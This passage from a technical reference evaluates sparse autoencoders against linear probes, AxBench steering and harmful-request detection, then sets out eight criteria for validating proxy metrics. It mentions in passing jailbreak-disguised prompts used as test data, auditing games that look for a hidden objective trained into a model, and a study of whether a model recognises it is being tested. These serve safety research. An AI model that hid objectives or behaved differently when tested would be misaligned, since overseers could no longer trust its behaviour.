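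Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also did better than dictionaries with 4,096 on the new scores, coverage and board reconstruction. The old proxies, loss recovered and L0, did not detect this improvement.

Researchers still choose the list of properties. The model may use a latent that fires whenever a rook threatens a queen, anywhere on the board, but that latent adds nothing to a score based on pieces and squares. Karvonen and colleagues added a second list, of strategic properties, for this reason, but no one can know that a list is complete.

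### Supervised dictionaries

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) evaluated sparse autoencoders against partial ground truth in a real language model. They used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer depends on three attributes, which are the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. The researchers used labels for these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, checked that it worked, and then compared sparse autoencoders with it in three ways.

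The first comparison covers the reconstruction as a whole. The evaluator replaces activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model can still do the task, and separately removes the reconstructions to see whether the model fails.

The second test measures control. To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, the evaluator removes a few active latents and adds a few from a sentence containing the other name. A good dictionary should need only a few such changes to match the effect of swapping the entire activation. The latents don't have to mean anything to a person, so the test doesn't penalise a dictionary for dividing up the task in an unexpected way.

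The third measures how well single latents match the attributes or simple combinations of them, using F1 scores.

The autoencoders found interpretable latents for the task, but they were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues also identified two faults. When an activation contained two relevant attributes, an autoencoder tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. It also tended to split an attribute with two values, such as which name comes first, into many latents with no clear meaning. Both faults also appeared in small artificial models.

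The supervised dictionary isn't necessarily the one the model uses, but its success proves that some dictionary works better for this task than those the autoencoders found. Building it required detailed knowledge of how the model does the task, which researchers have for very few tasks.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend synthetic data as a minimum test. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions that add together to form activations, and in SynthSAEBench this is true by design. They argue that an autoencoder that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may not hold. This is a reason to expect failures on the benchmark to carry over to language models, but not a reason to expect the same of successes.

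They also point out that their data reproduces several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka beats designs with better reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and a higher L0 makes latents miss fewer cases but produce more false positives. Supervised probes also beat the latents, with an average F1 of 0.97 versus 0.88 for the best autoencoder.

This agreement is encouraging but partly circular. The evidence that Matryoshka is better on language models comes from SAEBench scores, including TPP and SCR, and Chanin then used the synthetic data to judge those same scores. However, the case against TPP and SCR is also supported by results on Gemma, where they declined during training and were sensitive to the training seed.

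The ranking of designs also depends on how the synthetic data is built. Matryoshka leads in SynthSAEBench, whose hierarchies suit nested dictionaries, but it did badly on the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, whose features were independent. Nobody knows which kind of data is closer to a real model, since the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations are all guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several of these settings and found that Matryoshka generally kept its lead, but every version they report kept some hierarchy. A developer can use synthetic data to find out why a design fails, but has to test any advantage it shows again on a language model.

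## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a real task

The benchmarks in the previous section rank sparse autoencoders against one another. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests also has to decide whether to use an autoencoder at all, which means comparing it with the simplest method that might work. In the chess experiment, for example, the best autoencoder scored far higher than one trained on a random model, but linear probes scored about twice as high as the best autoencoder. A probe is therefore the better choice for anyone who has labels and only needs to recover the board state.

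### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared autoencoders with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. Each text was represented by Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token. The autoencoder method was a sparse probe of the kind used in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines, which used the raw activation, were logistic regression, the same regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

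There was good reason to expect the autoencoder to help, because if each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. This should matter most when the data are scarce or faulty.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated how a practitioner chooses a method. For each dataset, the practitioner tries every method in a toolkit, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. The simulation runs once with the five ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. The difference in test AUROC is the value of having the autoencoder, and it can be negative. For example, if the autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and logistic regression scores 0.90, the practitioner picks the autoencoder probe. If their test scores are 0.88 and 0.90, adding the autoencoder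 has lowered the test AUROC by 0.02. Picking the best of many autoencoders by their test scores would hide such losses.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
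| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so choosing a method by validation score makes little sense. For these two conditions, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

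In one of the shifted tasks, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

An earlier study found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the other probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an attentive probe on the raw activations, similar to those used for image encoders, the share fell to 8.7%. The comparison covered at most 60 datasets, so a single dataset moves the figure by about two percentage points.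 Still, more than half of the apparent gain came from giving the autoencoder probes more of the text than the others.

The autoencoders also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, including some that were labelled as grammatical. The combined vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked. Logistic regression flagged much the same kind of sentence, so finding the errors didn't require an autoencoder. But the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because a classifier with one input has less capacity to learn wrong labels.

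Among eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones performed slightly better at probing, but the improvement was smaller than the scatter in the results and not statistically significant.

### AxBench

A probe only reads activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which changes activations so that a model's answers include a chosen concept. Its concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept.

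The simplest rival, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The result is a direction w. Its dot product with an activation h detects the concept, and steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αw

A language model then rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

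score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, as when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses the labelled examples to learn one direction for both detection and steering.

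| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labels to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall in detection came from poor descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to name single words and miss broader ideas. But the latents chosen with labels only matched a classifier that counts words, which suggests that the artificial texts were easy to recognise by their vocabulary. The benchmark may therefore not show how well methods detect subtler concepts.

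Choosing latents with labels didn't improve steering. Detection scores are a poor guide to steering, since the linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. Similarly, the least-squares probe for birth years found a direction that Llama didn't use.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated what autoencoders can do. They matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also dropped latents that had little effect on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each latent. With tags from several of the 11 forums, steering Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though it remained below prompting. Skipping the output filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better labels.

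This is good evidence that some latents steer well. It is weaker evidence that an autoencoder can compete with LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, which suggests they were easier. The method picks the concepts its latents match best, whereas a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept has to use whatever latent is available. It also requires labelled posts, and a user with labels could apply the supervised methods in the table.

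### Interpretability and steering

Developers often assume that more interpretable latents give better control. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by comparing the automated interpretability scores of 90 autoencoders with their AxBench steering scores. The autoencoders covered three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

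The relation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, but with 15 autoencoders at each level, a value that small could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the model's next-word predictions. For the k most probable next tokens, with probabilities pⱼ, they compute

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ

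before and after amplifying a latent, and rank latents by the size of the change. Suppose k = 2 and amplifying a latent shifts the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. Cₖ rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the latent's score is 0.51. (The paper describes a higher Cₖ as a flatter distribution, but here the rise comes from a sharper one. The ranking isn't affected, since it ignores the sign.)

| Model | Steering, no selection | Selected by an earlier output-based score | Selected by change in Cₖ |
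|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selection more than doubled the scores in all three models. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best. Still, for steering a model, a latent's measured effect on the output is clearly a better criterion than how easy the latent is to describe.

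The τ between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection was −0.069. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability doesn't matter among the latents that steer best. But this τ doesn't measure how interpretability relates to the final steering score, so the more interpretable autoencoders could still have been better for steering after selection. For example, if one autoencoder improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and another from 0.20 to 0.36, the first has the larger percentage gain, but the second is still better for steering.

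### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested sparse autoencoders on a task with direct practical value, recognising when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only for the number of words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. A second test set of 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks, to test whether a probe had learned to recognise harmful intent or only the style of the training prompts.

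An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No probe on a single autoencoder latent could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on familiar prompts, but was clearly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

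The autoencoder had also discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.0018 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on the shifted data. Testing only on familiar data would have revealed almost none of this loss.

In response, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in the method, but that it could still be useful for some purposes. They based the decision on several negative results, including those from AxBench and the 113 datasets. They described their own result as disheartening but not enough by itself to justify the change.

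In a discussion of the results, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test can't distinguish a bad dictionary from a good one. Even if every latent were a true feature of the model and no feature were missing, a classifier restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts.

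Marks's objection is sound about the cause. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once, or on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, in which case no small set of latents would be enough. The loss of information in the reconstruction, however, is a fault of the autoencoder itself. Either way, the linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

### Looking for unknown concepts

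All of these tasks start from a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that autoencoders have the least to offer on such tasks. Once we know the concept, we can put it in a prompt or train a supervised method on labeled examples of it. An autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe on the autoencoder starts at a disadvantage. But if we want to find out what makes people click on a headline, we don't yet have a concept to label. An autoencoder's dictionary supplies thousands of candidates, few enough to search and specific enough to be informative.

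The usual method has three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out:

1. Run each document's embedding through a sparse autoencoder to get its latent values.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks.
3. Ask a language model to compare documents on which a selected latent fires strongly with documents on which it is silent, and to describe the difference.

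The description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. The 2026 paper extends the second step so that researchers can account for known factors. Otherwise, a latent for sport might look important only because sports stories run at weekends, when more people are reading.

Peng and colleagues point out that a latent can be useful for generating hypotheses even if it is an unreliable detector. Suppose a "protest" latent fires on only 60% of headlines about protests. Researchers can still get the concept "protest" from it, label every headline for that concept, and test the hypothesis without using the latent.

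The check catches false leads but not omissions. If the autoencoder has no latent for a concept, that concept won't be on the list. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the features that autoencoders missed were mostly the rare ones. A long list also produces many coincidences. Among 10,000 latents unrelated to clicks, about 500 would pass a test at the usual 5% level. The hypotheses therefore need to be tested on new data, with a correction for the number of tests. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines large-scale hypothesis generation with testing at the same scale.

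The main comparison with simpler methods is an earlier study by Movva and others, which Peng and colleagues summarise. On data that included news headlines and speeches in the US Congress, the autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or prompting a language model. It also beat the same procedure applied directly to text embeddings, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This is the right kind of comparison, but Movva is also an author of the position paper, so independent replications would make the case stronger.

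Other studies have used autoencoders to compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4 asks users for additional context far more often than GPT-5 does (a difference of 45.6 points), and that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a Qwen model. Peng and colleagues also cite an analysis of human preference data for training chatbots, in which people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that stressed environmental sustainability. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on protein models and found latents that predict how well a protein withstands heat.

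These are specific claims that others can check, which makes them more useful than a high interpretability score. But a simpler method might have found the same patterns. In the satellite data described earlier, a dictionary of random directions did as well as a trained one on the main measure of interpretability, so a specialised dictionary should also be compared with simpler methods.

The evidence that sparse autoencoders help find faults in datasets and models is mixed. Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to discover that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they doubted that linear probes alone would have led them to this. Fixing the data presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison did not measure this benefit of the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where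 AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also have found it by running a logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking what it responded to. An autoencoder can still be more practical because its dictionary gives several separate candidates to interpret, often with published descriptions, while a single classifier gives only one direction.

The same difficulty has come up in model auditing games, where investigators look for a hidden objective that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in the game his team ran. But this search requires access to the training data, which investigators don't always have.

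Marks sees more promise in cases where we know the unwanted concept but have no data that isolate it. With the biased biographies used for SCR, a person can read descriptions of the latents that a classifier uses and delete the latents about gender, without any examples of female professors or male nurses. An ordinary probe trained on the same biographies cannot tell gender from profession. But in the first experiment to try this, just deleting gendered words also worked well, so we would need a harder example to show the advantage.

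### What a proxy task should be like

At the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team turned these lessons into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. It also recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and introducing new or more complex methods only when those fail.

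Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that a proxy task should have an objective result and a clear connection to a concrete safety goal. His example is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complicated methods. The harmful-request task met both conditions, as well as Smith and colleagues' own requirement that people can describe the task without mentioning interpretability. A score such as L0 fails that requirement because nobody outside the field needs a low L0.

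*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-dataset study, argues similarly that without measurable gains on a useful task, it isn't clear whether the field is making progress. Their paper concedes that probing is still a proxy for usefulness. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind policy, warns that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. Adding labelled requests to an autoencoder's training, for instance, could help it detect harmful requests without making it any better at finding dangers that nobody has thought of.

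A proxy task also has to leave room for improvement. A linear probe already scored 0.999 at recognising harmful requests, so no new method could have done noticeably better, although the task could still show that autoencoders did worse. To test whether autoencoders help with discovery, researchers would need an auditing game with a planted flaw that prompting and searching the training data fail to find. They would then compare investigators working with and without the autoencoder for the same length of time.

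## How to check a proxy before relying on it

The eight criteria below draw on tests that psychologists and medical researchers developed for stand-in measurements, and on a separate body of theory about what happens when people start selecting on such a measurement. Both fields needed stand-ins because nobody can observe anxiety directly, and a trial that waits for patients to die may take many years. The criteria are this reference's own synthesis, and no source sets them out as a list. The pass marks are judgements that an evaluator can tighten for a high-stakes decision.

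### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test when there is no fully adequate measure to compare it with. In their example, a questionnaire score has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire may measure anxiety or academic ambition, and we can decide between them by checking other correlations that the two explanations predict differently. The score also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, but it hardly correlates with social class or career aims. This is the pattern we would expect if the questionnaire measures anxiety rather than ambition.

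Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, introduced a procedure for checking a measure against two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of something else. Both are necessary because every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended far more on how the children were rating one another than on courtesy.

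Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a table of such correlations:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait agree to a useful degree.
2. They agree more than two measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Scores for representations are often not independent in this sense. Across 260 vision models, Arputharaj and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.999 between Self-Cluster and another label-free score, diffusion spectral entropy. Both depend on the same table of similarities between vectors, so reporting both provides only one piece of evidence. A proxy can also share its method with the target evaluation. Self-Cluster's correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.18 under a least-squares classifier and −0.53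 under a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares pairs of vectors just as Self-Cluster does. The nearest-neighbour figure is the relevant one for someone building a search tool, but it is weak evidence that the encoder is good in general.

For sparse autoencoders, sparse probing and automated interpretability both depend only on when latents activate, so agreement between them is not evidence that the latents' directions are right.

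### Prentice's condition and the surrogate paradox

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation between the two is not enough. A surrogate should "capture" the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In its simplest form, the condition is

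P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, since otherwise a useless measurement could meet the first condition.

A surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

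For an encoder, the training method takes the place of the treatment. Suppose that encoders with a probe accuracy of 70% reach 80% after fine-tuning if they come from method A, and 84% if they come from method B. Probe accuracy may still rank the encoders within each method, but it fails Prentice's condition for comparisons between them. An evaluator can test this by fitting

target = a + b × proxy + c × method

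and checking whether c is close to zero.

Few surrogates meet the condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A workable version requires only that c be small compared with the differences that matter for the decision.

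Ignoring the condition can be dangerous. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. In this surrogate paradox, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome.

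The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. The drug prevents many irregular heart rhythms but also raises every patient's risk of death by 8 percentage points through a separate mechanism.

| | Patients with irregular rhythm | Deaths among them | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| With the drug | 20% | 28% | 13% | 16% |

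In both rows, patients with an irregular rhythm die more often, so the surrogate predicts the outcome within each group. The failure appears only when we compare patients with the same rhythm across the two rows.

According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, larger improvements in a surrogate can still predict larger improvements in survival if the harm from such side effects is unrelated to the surrogate, but may predict nothing if the harm grows in proportion to the benefit. DINOv3 was closer to the second case, since the same long training that raised its ImageNet probe score also damaged its patch vectors.

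### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. The table gives examples for representations.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects luck as well as quality | The best of 25 probe settings looks better on the test images than it will on new ones |
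| Extremal | Top scores come from cases unlike those in which the proxy worked | An autoencoder that memorises its inputs reconstructs them perfectly |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing the goal | Stretching an encoder's weak directions raises RankMe but adds no information |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the score | A developer reports only the settings at which a new design beats its rival |

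Any inexact score produces the regressional effect, but selecting for a higher score still raises the expected value of the goal. The extremal effect can arise because the evaluator fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or because the relation between score and goal changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

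Causal effects are easy to overlook when a proxy has passed every test on existing encoders. Those tests provide little evidence about an encoder altered to raise its proxy score, so the evaluator has to measure the target again after the change.

### What a correlation is worth

The cost of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator scores n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If proxy and target are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the winner's target value exceeds the average candidate's by an expected

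gain = ρ × (expected highest of n standard normal values)

in standard deviations of the target. For 20 candidates, the expected highest value is 1.87. At a correlation of 0.26, like that of ImageNet probe accuracy in the image-generation study, picking the best of 20 encoders gains 0.26 × 1.87, or about 0.49 standard deviations. At 0.85, like that of the simplest spatial score, the gain is about 1.59.

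| Candidates | Gain at ρ = 0.26 | Gain at ρ = 0.85 | Gain at ρ = 0.85, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.59 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 2.13 | −0.98 |

Improving the proxy helps more than adding candidates: choosing among five encoders with the strong proxy gains more than choosing among 100 with the weak one.

The last column does not assume normality. Each candidate has a 5% chance of a fault that adds 10 standard deviations to its score and leaves its target value one standard deviation below average. With five candidates, usually none is faulty and the proxy still helps. With 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one is faulty, and a faulty one always scores highest. With 100, the evaluator almost always picks a faulty encoder.

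El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of continuing to optimise a proxy depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails favour what they call the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation harms the goal, over the weak form, in which it is merely useless. A correlation measured on 20 ordinary encoders can't show which form applies, because encoders with very large discrepancies are rare and probably not in the sample.

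Correlations also shrink when the candidates are similar. A proxy that easily separates very good encoders from very bad ones may be little help in choosing among the good ones. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives a standard formula, known as Thorndike Case 2, for estimating the correlation in a wide pool from the one in a narrow pool. Solved in the other direction, it is

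r = R u / √(1 − R² + R² u²)

where R is the correlation in the wide pool, r the correlation in the narrow one, and u the proxy's standard deviation in the narrow pool divided by that in the wide pool. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. With R = 0.85 and u = 0.3,

r = 0.255 / √(0.2775 + 0.0650) ≈ 0.44

The proxy now ranks about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% in the wide pool. If the narrow pool is also roughly normal, picking the candidate with the best proxy score out of 20 gains about 0.48 of the target's original standard deviation. This is almost the same gain as the proxy with a correlation of 0.26 gives in the wide pool. A correlation of 0.85 from a published comparison of very different encoders is therefore much less useful to someone choosing among similar ones.

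### Eight criteria

Several of these criteria extend Chanin's five requirements for autoencoder scores to proxies in general.

1. **A named target and a measured link to it.** The evaluator writes down the user, task, allowed adaptation, data and decision, then measures both proxy and target on a sample of items. The sample has to be large enough. A correlation of 0.85 across 20 unrelated encoders has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.94, and across ten encoders the interval starts at 0.47. Several sizes of one architecture count as little more than a single encoder. The proxy passes if the correlation at the lower end of the interval would still give a worthwhile gain, and if the training method adds little once the proxy is known.

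2. **A clear margin over a null.** The null has to randomise whatever the proxy is supposed to measure. An autoencoder with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes in Chanin's audit, and Chanin warns that a reader could mistake such an object for a weak but meaningful autoencoder. The trained one scored 0.881. An autoencoder with a score of 0.80 has therefore achieved only 0.055 of the available 0.136, or 40% of the trained autoencoder's advantage. The proxy passes if trained items beat the null by more than the noise, and by enough that the remaining range can separate good items from poor ones.

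3. **Top marks for a known perfect case.** The evaluator builds an object that is ideal for the target and scores it. SCR failed this test on synthetic data, as described earlier. RankMe fails it for a task with ten equally common classes. The ideal vector for that task has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, which gives a RankMe of 10, while pure noise in 768 dimensions scores nearly 768. A defender of RankMe could reply that this vector would be useless for any other task, which is a good reason to name the target first. The proxy passes if nothing beats the perfect case by more than the noise, and if the score falls steadily as the evaluator damages that case, for example by replacing 10%, 20% and then 50% of a dictionary with random directions.

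4. **Noise below the differences being read.** Repeating the evaluation gives the smallest reliable difference, and retraining the object gives a larger and more realistic one. Five repeats are a bare minimum. If their standard deviation is s, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s, according to Chanin. Comparisons between pairs of runs need particular care. Five runs make ten pairs, but *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such pairs as dependent, since each run appears in four of them. The proxy passes if the gap that would change the decision exceeds the smallest reliable difference.

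5. **Correct ranking among the items actually compared.** The evaluator repeats the first check on the shortlist, or on items that differ as little as those on the shortlist do. The direction of a correlation can change as well as its size. On ImageNet, Self-Cluster had a correlation of −0.57 with accuracy among ResNets and +0.54 among ConvNeXt models, a newer convolutional design, so lower scores went with better models in one family and worse models in the other. Where nobody can measure the target, the evaluator can at least check whether separate training runs pick the same winner. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoders three times each, SCR with ten deletions picked a different winner each time. The proxy passes if its correlation with the target is clearly positive within the shortlist. Agreement between training runs is a weaker pass, since random scores would pick the same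 one of four items in all three runs 1 time in 16.

6. **Stability under arbitrary settings.** The evaluator lists the settings that nobody has a strong reason to prefer, such as the probe's batch size or the number of latents it may use, and changes them one at a time. On Chanin's similar autoencoders, sparse probing with one latent and with ten gave rankings that had a correlation of −0.4. A setting that follows from the intended use is not arbitrary, so a search tool that uses cosine similarity needs testing only with cosine similarity. The proxy passes if the rankings under different settings have correlations of at least 0.9, ignoring swaps between items that are within noise of each other.

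7. **Survival under selection or direct optimisation.** For selection, the evaluator measures the target on a few top-scoring items and a few random ones, and compares the difference with the gain that the correlation predicts. A much smaller difference is a sign of long tails. For optimisation, the evaluator changes an item so that its score rises, then measures the target. The earlier experiment of adding DINOv2's class token to every patch was a test of this kind, and probe accuracy failed it as a proxy for guiding an image generator. The proxy passes if the target keeps rising at the strongest level of selection or optimisation that anyone will apply. If developers will train directly on the score, a test that only picks among finished encoders isn't enough.

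8. **A comparison with a cheap baseline.** A proxy may predict the target only because both follow something simpler, such as model size. The partial correlation removes this influence:

 r_PT·B = (r_PT − r_PB r_TB) / √[(1 − r_PB²)(1 − r_TB²)]

 where P is the proxy, T the target and B the baseline. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.60 with the target and 0.80 with model size, and size has a correlation of 0.70 with the target. The partial correlation is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09, so the proxy adds almost nothing to a count of the parameters. The object itself also needs a rival, such as a linear probe in place of an autoencoder. The proxy passes if it predicts the target better than the cheap baseline does, and the object passes if it beats the simplest method that uses the same labels.

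### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since a proxy that fails one doesn't need a more laborious check. The first can be reproducing a published score, which catches mistakes in the evaluator's own code. Chanin did this for a public Gemma autoencoder, and eight of nine scores came within 0.012 of the published values. The ninth, SCR with 500 deletions, was 0.042 lower, a difference close to that score's standard deviation on the same autoencoder.

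| Step | Checks | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the target (1) | Writing |
| 2 | Reproduce a published score, then score a random object (2) and a perfect one (3) | A few evaluations |
| 3 | Repeat with new seeds (4) and new settings (6) | Tens of evaluations |
| 4 | Compare with model size and a simple method (8) | Little computation, some labels |
| 5 | Measure the target on a sample (1) and on the shortlist (5) | Labels or expert time |
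| 6 | Train frozen baselines (2), retrain the items (4), and select or optimise on the score (7) | New training runs |

The last step is necessary for a developer who plans to spend months improving a design against a score. Someone choosing among finished encoders can skip most of it, because there is nothing to retrain and the only selection is their choice of encoder.

### An invented case

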